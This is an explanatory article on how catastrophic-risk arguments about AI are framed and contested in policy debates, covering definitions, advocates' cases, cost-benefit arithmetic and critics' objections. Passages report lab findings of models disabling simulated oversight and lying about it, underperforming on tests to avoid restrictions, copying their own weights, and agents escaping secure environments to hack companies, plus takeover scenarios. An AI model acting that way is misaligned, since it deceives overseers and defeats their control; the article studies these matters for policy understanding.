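# Catastrophic-risk framing in AI policy debates, and why policymakers have not agreed on it

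## What catastrophic risk means and what agreement would look like

Catastrophic-risk framing presents advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to governments and the public as something that could kill very large numbers of people, wreck economies or escape human control. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this worry decades earlier, but it became part of everyday politics only in 2023. That year, researchers and company heads warned governments in public letters about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Some officials took up the warning and some dismissed it, and many who believed it could not agree on what to do.

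Policymakers have not agreed partly because people in this debate use "catastrophic", "existential" and "loss of control" as if everyone meant the same thing by them, when their meanings vary widely.

### How large, by what route, and when

A catastrophic risk from AI is a chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic damage, but people choose different thresholds for that scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Brookings' *What is California's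 AI safety law* gives the example of a frontier model that produces designs for new biological weapons, which could meet either threshold, while an attack on one city's hospitals might meet only California's.

The meaning of a risk estimate also depends on the threshold for catastrophe. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practice continued. A large enough financial loss or the global collapse of democracy would count as catastrophic, so this is very different from a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. The same paper cites an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. A legislator who hears both figures without the definitions could easily conclude that one group must be wrong.

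Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. In the usual example, a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, pursues a goal nobody intended and kills everyone as a side effect.

Existential risk covers more than extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) included the risk of any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and extinction is one of his four classes. In another, people survive but progress stops for good, for instance because a stable world regime blocks all further technological change. Bostrom groups such outcomes with extinction because both destroy the future, which could be very long. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, that makes about 10^16 lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage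 point (10^-8) is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. This estimate assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Anyone who rejects either assumption will not arrive at that number, but may still think extinction very bad.

Even philosophers find the term hard to define. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so what matters is extinction that comes too early. American law defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does. Congress passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, described in a RAND Corporation study by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), and the US Code (GovInfo) limits existential risk to human extinction. Bostrom would count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but the statute's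 term would not cover it.

Misuse and loss of control describe how harm comes about. Misuse is deliberate, as when criminals use a general-purpose model to write malicious code for a cyberattack. This already happens, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. For example, a model might copy itself to other computers and keep running after its operators try to shut it down. Bengio's panel describes part of this happening in a laboratory, where researchers presented code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to a model as its own, and it copied them to new servers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*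 (2026) also describes a passive version, in which people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so or because they trust the machine's judgment.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organization Apollo Research, looked for a common definition of loss of control and found none. Bengio's panel counts control as lost only if regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees: a deviation that people can easily contain, a bounded loss that they can contain at great cost, and a strict loss that is permanent and as severe as extinction. They fear that without a scale like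 this, people will raise alarms over small failures and officials will stop listening.

Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes and harm to children. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on incident records up to August 2026 from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. These records include harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. Some present harms are also misuse, such as when a swindler uses AI to imitate a relative's voice and extract money. The dispute is over how much attention to give to harms people can count today and how much to larger ones that may never come.

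### What a frame is

Two people can share all these definitions and still describe AI to a legislator in ways that support opposite votes. Communication scholars would say they use different frames. In *Framing*, Robert Entman (1993) defines framing an issue as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can do up to four things: define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American news during the cold war presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgment and American support for the other side as the remedy.

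An advocate of AI regulation might say, "Reckless companies are racing to build machines that could kill us all, so Congress must stop them." The problem is machines that could kill everyone, the cause is a race between companies, the moral judgment is "reckless," and the remedy is intervention by Congress. The sentence leaves out foreign developers, criminals, present harms and any good the machines might do. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as the contents, because most people do not think of the missing alternatives themselves.

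His best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", 22 percent chose it. The participants were volunteers responding to a hypothetical disease, so the result is a poor guide to how far wording can move a legislator who has settled views and answers to constituents. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

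The remedy is the least fixed of the four parts. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) applied Entman's functions to writing about generative AI and identified five recurring recommendations: expand access to the technology, resist it, regulate it, reduce its harm, or reform it. AI professionals often disagree about how fast AI should develop. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined 57 interviews with an analysis of newspaper articles and social media posts, and found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up was one of three main debates in which frames competed. The paper draws on a model of competing frames within a single organization, in which either one frame prevails or the organization stays divided and postpones its decisions. Congress differs from a firm, but the second outcome fairly describes how it has dealt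 with frontier AI.

### Three groups, with one text for each

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, sort the debate into three groups according to what each regards as the risk.

Existential-risk proponents expect that superintelligence, if anyone builds it on the present course, will disempower or destroy humanity. To represent them, Oldenburg and Papyshev chose *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide "off switch" for such development. Accelerationists instead fear stagnation and regulation. Their text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who holds that technology and free markets can solve any material problem. Critical AI scholars focus on surveillance, exploited labor and racial bias. Their text is a 2022 statement of research philosophy from the Distributed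 AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants affected communities to shape technology and to be free to refuse it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each of the three groups treats the future as fixed unless the world adopts its remedy. This fits MIRI well but DAIR less well, since refusing to build a harmful system is a choice, and readers have to infer the fatalism from DAIR's account of entrenched inequality.

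The larger limit is that the evidence consists of one manifesto per group. Oldenburg and Papyshev call the result a snapshot and leave open how such ideas reach policymakers. People also state their views most starkly in manifestos, and DAIR's is mainly about how to conduct research. Some positions combine the concerns of different groups. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves describe Britain's AI Security Institute as working on both loss of control and bias. Another study, which Anthis and colleagues cite, adds a fourth narrative of "balanced risks". The three groups show the extremes of the debate well enough, but they are little help in predicting how a particular legislator will vote.

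### Four levels of agreement

For that it is more useful to separate four questions, which people often run together when they ask whether a politician "takes AI risk seriously":

1. Is the risk real?
2. Is it urgent?
3. Must government act?
4. By which measure?

Experts still disagree about how plausible a catastrophe is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts think a loss of control over AI could plausibly lead even to human extinction, while others believe that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" about how urgently to act. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed.

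The third question is separate because someone can think a danger is real and near and still doubt that a legislature can do much about it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) traces this reasoning through the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses repeatedly described AI as unstoppable, and Senator Richard Blumenthal came to believe that legislation to slow it would not happen. He still introduced a later bill with Senator Josh Hawley that, as Stix and colleagues report, would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. The bill therefore answers the fourth question with evaluation rather than a slowdown.

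Two hypothetical legislators, Hale and Marsh, both believe there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill millions of people within ten years, and both want government to act. They are voting on a bill that would require companies to get a license before training a frontier model. Hale votes for it because Hale thinks no company will slow down while its rivals continue. Marsh expects regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they should restrain, and thinks the largest developers would use the license to keep out smaller ones. Marsh votes against the bill but would have supported one that made developers pay for the damage their models cause.

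Marsh already accepts the danger, so another alarming experiment would not change Marsh's vote, but a better-designed licensing office might. If Marsh instead thought the danger was forty years away, Marsh would vote the same way. In that case, redesigning the office would not change the vote, but evidence about timing could matter a great deal.

People also do not have to answer the questions in order. A legislator who doubts that the risk is real may still want some preparation because being wrong could do great harm. Another who finds talk of extinction absurd may vote for Hale's license out of anger about deepfakes. A vote alone is therefore weak evidence of what a legislator believes about catastrophe.

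### Chronology, 2014 to December 2026

- 2014: Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
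- November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes what CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* calls a previous version of SB 53.
- January 2025: Bengio's panel publishes the first International AI Safety Report. President Donald Trump signs an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
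- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first US statute to focus squarely on AI safety, according to Wharton's *SB 53*.
- February 2026: Bengio's panel publishes its second report, in time for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.
- December 2026: Congress has passed no federal law on frontier AI.

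## How advocates present the danger

People who warn governments about AI make four main arguments: that AI systems could escape human control, that criminals and hostile states could use AI for weapons and cyberattacks, that the danger should be ranked with nuclear war and pandemics, and that competition keeps any one developer from slowing down. Campaigners often combine these in a single speech, but each argument concerns a different cause, so a legislator can accept one and reject the rest.

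### Loss of control to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make this case in its starkest form. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and Nate Soares is its president. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains, they regard losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

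1. Someone builds an AI far smarter than any person.
2. The AI has developed goals of its own, which its makers did not choose.
3. Those goals conflict with what people want.
4. The AI wins the conflict easily, and everyone dies.

The second step depends on how developers make these systems. They train a model on examples and feedback rather than writing its goals by hand, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a mismatch of this kind in a system too powerful for anyone to correct could lead it to kill people, even if it did not hate them.

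A sympathetic *Book Review* on the site GreaterWrong states a qualification that the book's title leaves out: everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence in roughly today's conditions and with roughly today's methods. The reviewer agrees, but would add "probably". That word makes a large difference because the probabilities of the four steps multiply, so people who find every step plausible can still reach very different conclusions. Someone who gives each step a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up at about 66 percent, while someone who gives each step 50 percent ends up at about 6 percent.

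Bengio's panel lists three conditions that a loss of control would require: an AI must be able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and work in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents laboratory evidence on the first two. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models have also become better at recognizing tests, so good behavior on a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

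The panel considered evidence up to December 2025 and concluded that the systems of that time could not cause a loss of control, partly because they lost track of long tasks. It also noted that the length of task AI systems could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August 2026, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) had reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Breaking into a company is far easier than holding out against everyone who tries to regain control, but the incidents undermine the assumption that developers can contain such systems while testing them. Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on theory for their claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, since none exists.

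Their remedy is an immediate halt. If one builder anywhere could doom everyone, a national law is not enough, so MIRI offers a draft treaty among the book's online resources. Testing each model before release would do little to reassure someone who thinks a dangerous model could pass the test.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the general public. In his review of the book, the blogger Scott Alexander contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who think moderate language keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. He says MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully hedged messages and might turn against AI if someone put the case bluntly. He adds that both groups believe what they say and would not want to soften it for effect.

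### Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks

Advocates argue that people could misuse AI to cause mass harm even if AI never develops a goal of its own. Some people already want to cause such harm, but most lack the skill. AI can supply part of that skill, so more people can attempt an attack and experienced attackers can attempt more of them. Eventually, one of these attacks could be catastrophic.

In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing book by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim that accompanies a wider report the federation produced with the Future of Life Institute. The book divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, as national security analysts often do. If a gang attacks a power company, the threat is the gang, and AI increases it by reducing the time and expertise needed to break in.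 The vulnerability is the company's network and any employee who might trust a convincing email. The consequence depends on how far the outage spreads, for instance to hospitals and water pumps. A government could restrict the gang's access to AI, help the company secure its network, or make sure that hospitals have backup power.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws the organizers had planted in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. The report's panel could not tell whether AI had made attacks more common or more severe overall, because better detection might explain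 some of the recorded increase. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the same flaws first.

The US government has already acted on this worry. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners to allow time to assess the model, and that it had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities.

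The danger of AI helping someone make biological weapons is harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. An attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Researchers run "uplift studies" to measure how much AI helps, comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. These studies use harmless stand-in tasks because the real ones could break laws and treaties. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and quickly went out of date as models improved. A more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help.

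Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons. Advocates want governments to treat uncertainty the same way, and the companies' example helps their case because the companies had a commercial reason to release quickly.

The briefing book's remedies are correspondingly moderate, and none would prohibit anyone from building a more powerful model. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim want governments to test systems under realistic conditions, watch for early signs of dangerous capabilities and hire people who can evaluate AI. They also recommend stricter rules for the most capable systems, independent evaluation of high-stakes uses, faster development of defensive technology and preparation for failures.

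The Federation of American Scientists wrote its book for policymakers, including those who have not made up their minds. It describes three views of AI, as hype, as a powerful but normal technology, or as a path to superintelligence, and recommends measures meant to make sense under all three. This makes the recommendations easy to accept, but it excludes anything worth doing only if superintelligence is near. The book also suggests that officials ask anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether that evidence will arrive before the chance to act has passed. For misuse, a good uplift study could provide that evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares would find the questions harder to answer, because the only conclusive test of their prediction would be the disaster itself.

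### Comparison with nuclear war and pandemics

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. According to the release, no leader from Meta had signed.

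Advocates use the comparison to argue that governments, which already spend money to prevent or prepare for rare disasters, should give AI similar attention if it could be as destructive. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to build institutions for AI. He also wanted the kind of discussion that nuclear scientists had before the first atomic bomb, and as much international effort as countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

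The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* offers a list of names as its evidence, with no experiment or probability. The list was meant to show that the concern is respectable, and it can do that, but finding out how many researchers disagree requires surveys. The statement explains that people can find it difficult to voice worries about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion. It was also meant to create "common knowledge", so that worried experts would know that others shared their concern. The intended audience therefore included other experts, along with journalists, policymakers and the public.

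Comparing AI to nuclear war and pandemics helps get it onto the agenda but gives little help in deciding what to do, because those two dangers call for different measures. Governments try to prevent nuclear war by negotiating with a few other governments and checking weapons and materials, but they deal with pandemics by monitoring outbreaks and developing vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists adds that nuclear weapons began inside governments and stayed with a small number of actors, while private companies lead AI development and the technology spreads quickly across many fields. Software that anyone can copy is also harder to inspect than uranium.

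Leaving out a remedy also made the statement easier to sign, because the heads of three competing companies could endorse it without promising to change anything. In Entman's terms, it defines a problem but hardly names a cause. The phrase "a global priority" could mean a research grant or a worldwide prohibition. A legislator who agrees with every word has answered the first of the four questions, whether the risk is real, but has made little progress on the fourth.

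### A race that leaves no developer free to slow down

Many advocates think that even well-meaning developers will take dangerous risks because each fears losing to a less careful rival. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each choose between six more months of safety testing and immediate release. If both test, each earns 5. If only one tests, it earns 1 and its rival earns 8. If both release, each earns 3. Each company earns more by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and earn 3 instead of 5. These figures don't include the harm to everyone else if an untested model goes wrong.

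A legislature can change the result by penalizing early release. With a penalty of 4, a company that releases early while its rival tests gets 4 (8 minus 4), which is less than it would get by testing too. If both release early, each gets less than it would by testing while the other releases. A voluntary promise does not change the payoffs this way, and neither does a national penalty if the rival is in another country, which is why this argument so often ends in a call for a treaty.

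*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of the race, is a story about a company called OpenBrain that automates most of its own research. By mid-2027 the company's AI agents speed up progress tenfold, and they then produce an AI that is better at research than any human. An arms race makes it hard to stop, while attempts to keep the systems aligned with human intentions weaken. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and humanity loses, and another in which the developers slow down.

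The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, describes it as an attempt at accurate prediction rather than a recommendation. The group wanted a broad public conversation and offered prizes for debating or countering the scenario. Readers could easily mistake the scenario's detail for confidence. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland, a co-author, acknowledged that vaguer stories are more likely to be true. He still thought it useful to work through a specific one, even if that version was unlikely. The overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the writing began, so he then thought the events were about as likely to come later as sooner.

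Other advocates thought the story too hopeful. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario but calls only the race ending realistic, and says the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". The disagreement is about whether a late change of course could work. Someone who thinks it could has reason to wait for clearer warning signs, while MIRI has reason to want a halt now.

There is less direct evidence for the race than the reasoning behind it suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers, and that governments increasingly see AI as a matter of strategic advantage, but these are mostly incentives. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and some added safeguards to models before releasing them, so some companies were still taking precautions despite the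 competition. The report found little evidence on how well such voluntary measures work over time.

In July 2026, some of the people behind *AI 2027* published their own proposed remedy. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that they want a deal between all major world powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but slowly. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, said that changes that might otherwise happen in one year could then take perhaps a decade.

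This version of the case applies most directly to governments, since only they can bind all the competitors at once. It also carries a risk for advocates, because an official who hears that the country is in a race may decide to win it, especially if a rival cannot be trusted to keep an agreement. Whether a "verified" agreement can meet that objection depends on how well inspectors could detect a secret project.

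### From testing to prohibition

Several other proposals fall between the briefing book's tests and MIRI's halt. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026), policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responds to a joint statement by heads of state by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. These limits would target the mechanism that drives the story in *AI 2027* without restricting other AI development. Andrea Miotti (2026), of the campaign group ControlAI, goes further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, arguing that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

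The best-known call for prohibition came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released a statement whose signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

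The 2023 statement named extinction as a risk without specifying a remedy. The 2025 statement does specify one, but it mentions extinction only in an introductory paragraph, at the end of a list that also includes economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security. People can therefore sign it because they fear for their jobs or their liberty, without deciding whether AI might kill everyone.

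Signatories disagree about what the statement asks for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings fit the text, because a ban that can be lifted under certain conditions is also a safety requirement, though one that nobody can yet meet. The choice between the two descriptions depends on how soon one expects developers to meet the conditions.

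A legislator would have to settle details that the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* leaves open. If "broad consensus" means 80 percent of researchers, a minority of 21 percent could keep the prohibition in force forever. The legislator would also have to decide who counts as a researcher and how to measure public support. Definitions of superintelligence vary too. Hardin describes AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the statement's introduction uses the phrase "essentially all". An AI that outperforms everyone at 60 percent of cognitive tasks would violate a law that used Hardin's definition but not one that used the introduction's.

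The institute released a poll with the statement. In the poll, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone outside the 5 percent. That goes beyond the poll's finding, because a person can want rules for AI, or have no opinion, without opposing the race.

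Some campaigns now try to reach voters through video creators they already watch. The Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* pledge calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, and its organizers say the creators who lead it have more than 300 million subscribers. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The pledge's site collects postal codes so that it can send each signature to the signer's own representative. It also mentions scams, deepfakes and children's exposure to algorithms alongside the possibility that AI could end humanity. In 2023 the center relied on the prestige of its signatories. Legislators now hear the warning from constituents as well, some of whom may have signed mainly because of present harms.

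### What a small chance is worth

Some advocates argue that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies considerable effort if the damage would be large enough. They direct this argument at officials who doubt that a catastrophe is likely. Bostrom's calculation includes future generations, but an American official can count only people now living in the United States and still get a very large number.

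Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and a law would cut that risk to 0.9 percent. Among 340 million Americans, the law would save 340,000 lives in expectation. When American agencies assess safety rules, they typically value preventing a death at $13 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the law is worth about $4.4 trillion.

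If the risk starts at 0.001 percent, the same law saves an expected 340 lives and is worth $4.4 billion. The table compares these benefits with a hypothetical cost of $50 billion.

| Starting extinction risk | Expected American lives saved | Value of the law | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 340,000 | $4.4 trillion | $88 |
| 0.1% | 34,000 | $442 billion | $8.80 |
| 0.01% | 3,400 | $44 billion | $0.88 |
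| 0.001% | 340 | $4.4 billion | $0.09 |

The thousandfold spread in estimates makes it hard for an official to defend the result to a budget office, a hostile committee or a judge. An official who proposes a rule on car brakes can point to crash records. No such records exist for human extinction, so an official regulating AI must choose a starting risk largely on judgment, and that choice determines whether the law appears worthwhile. An opponent can reach the opposite conclusion by using a lower number in the same arithmetic, and the official would seem to have chosen the number to suit the law.

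The other inputs are uncertain too. Nobody has measured how much a licensing or testing law reduces extinction risk. If the reduction is a thousandth rather than a tenth, every benefit in the table falls by another factor of a hundred. The law could also increase the risk if it pushes development toward less careful companies abroad. The $13 million figure is also doubtful at this scale. Multiplying it by the number of Americans gives about $4,400 trillion, more than a hundred times what the country produces in a year, so the figure no longer reflects what people would actually pay.

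Advocates can reply that an official does not need an exact probability. If the law costs $50 billion and reduces the risk by a tenth, it breaks even at a starting risk of about 0.011 percent, or 1 in 9,000. The official only has to defend the claim that the risk is higher than that. An official who rejects the law without choosing a number has in practice treated the risk as lower. The calculation also leaves out about 8 billion people in other countries, and including them would multiply the benefits by more than twenty.

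Another reply is to average the estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the right figure is 1 percent, and a 90 percent chance that it is 0.001 percent. The average risk is then about 0.1 percent, and the law is worth about $446 billion, nearly nine times its cost. The mathematics is sound, but about 99 percent of that value comes from the estimate the official thinks is probably wrong. Someone could justify almost any law this way by persuading an official that a high enough estimate has even a small chance of being right.

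The break-even version is easier to defend, and it favors cheap measures. A $500 million testing program that cut extinction risk by only a hundredth would break even at a starting risk of about 0.0011 percent, or 1 in 90,000, before counting any ordinary cyberattacks it helped prevent. An official who puts the risk at 1 in 20,000 could therefore support the testing program and vote against the $50 billion law.

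## How critics answer, and how well their objections hold

Some critics of catastrophic-risk framing think the warnings keep governments from regulating AI properly, while others think they have already produced too much regulation. Critics make five main objections: the warnings distract from present harms, they serve AI companies' interests, AI will spread too slowly to do what advocates fear, the evidence is too speculative to legislate on, and restraint would let China take the lead.

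### Distraction from present harms

This objection spread within weeks of the May 2023 statement on extinction. *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already posing risks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) trace its reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*: doomsday talk encourages countries to race, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* for focusing on real harm rather than "end-of-humanity hype".

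According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The paper adds that the people who fear extinction mostly live in rich countries, while disinformation and other present harms may hit poorer countries hardest. Sinha (2026) complains in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety fears "completely hijacked" the policy conversation in September 2026, as they have about once a year since 2023.

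Swoboda and colleagues tested the logic by writing the argument out as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer debate toward future risks, and leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. Together the premises imply that the talk does distract from present harms, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

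Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. Executives have a strong voice in AI policy, but they have had one in other industries too, and tobacco and energy executives used theirs to play down risks. Among politicians, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but accepts that some trade-offs exist. For example, a government worried about bias might pay to clean up training data, which would do little against a superintelligence.

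Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, but readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves. Its important gap is that the evidence shows present harms still received attention, but not how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. For example, a governor who signs five deepfake bills might otherwise have signed eight.

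An experiment can deal with that problem by comparing people who heard the warning with people who did not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all the texts would have the same tone.

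Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate risks lower.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
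| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
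| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would pass the usual cutoff by luck.

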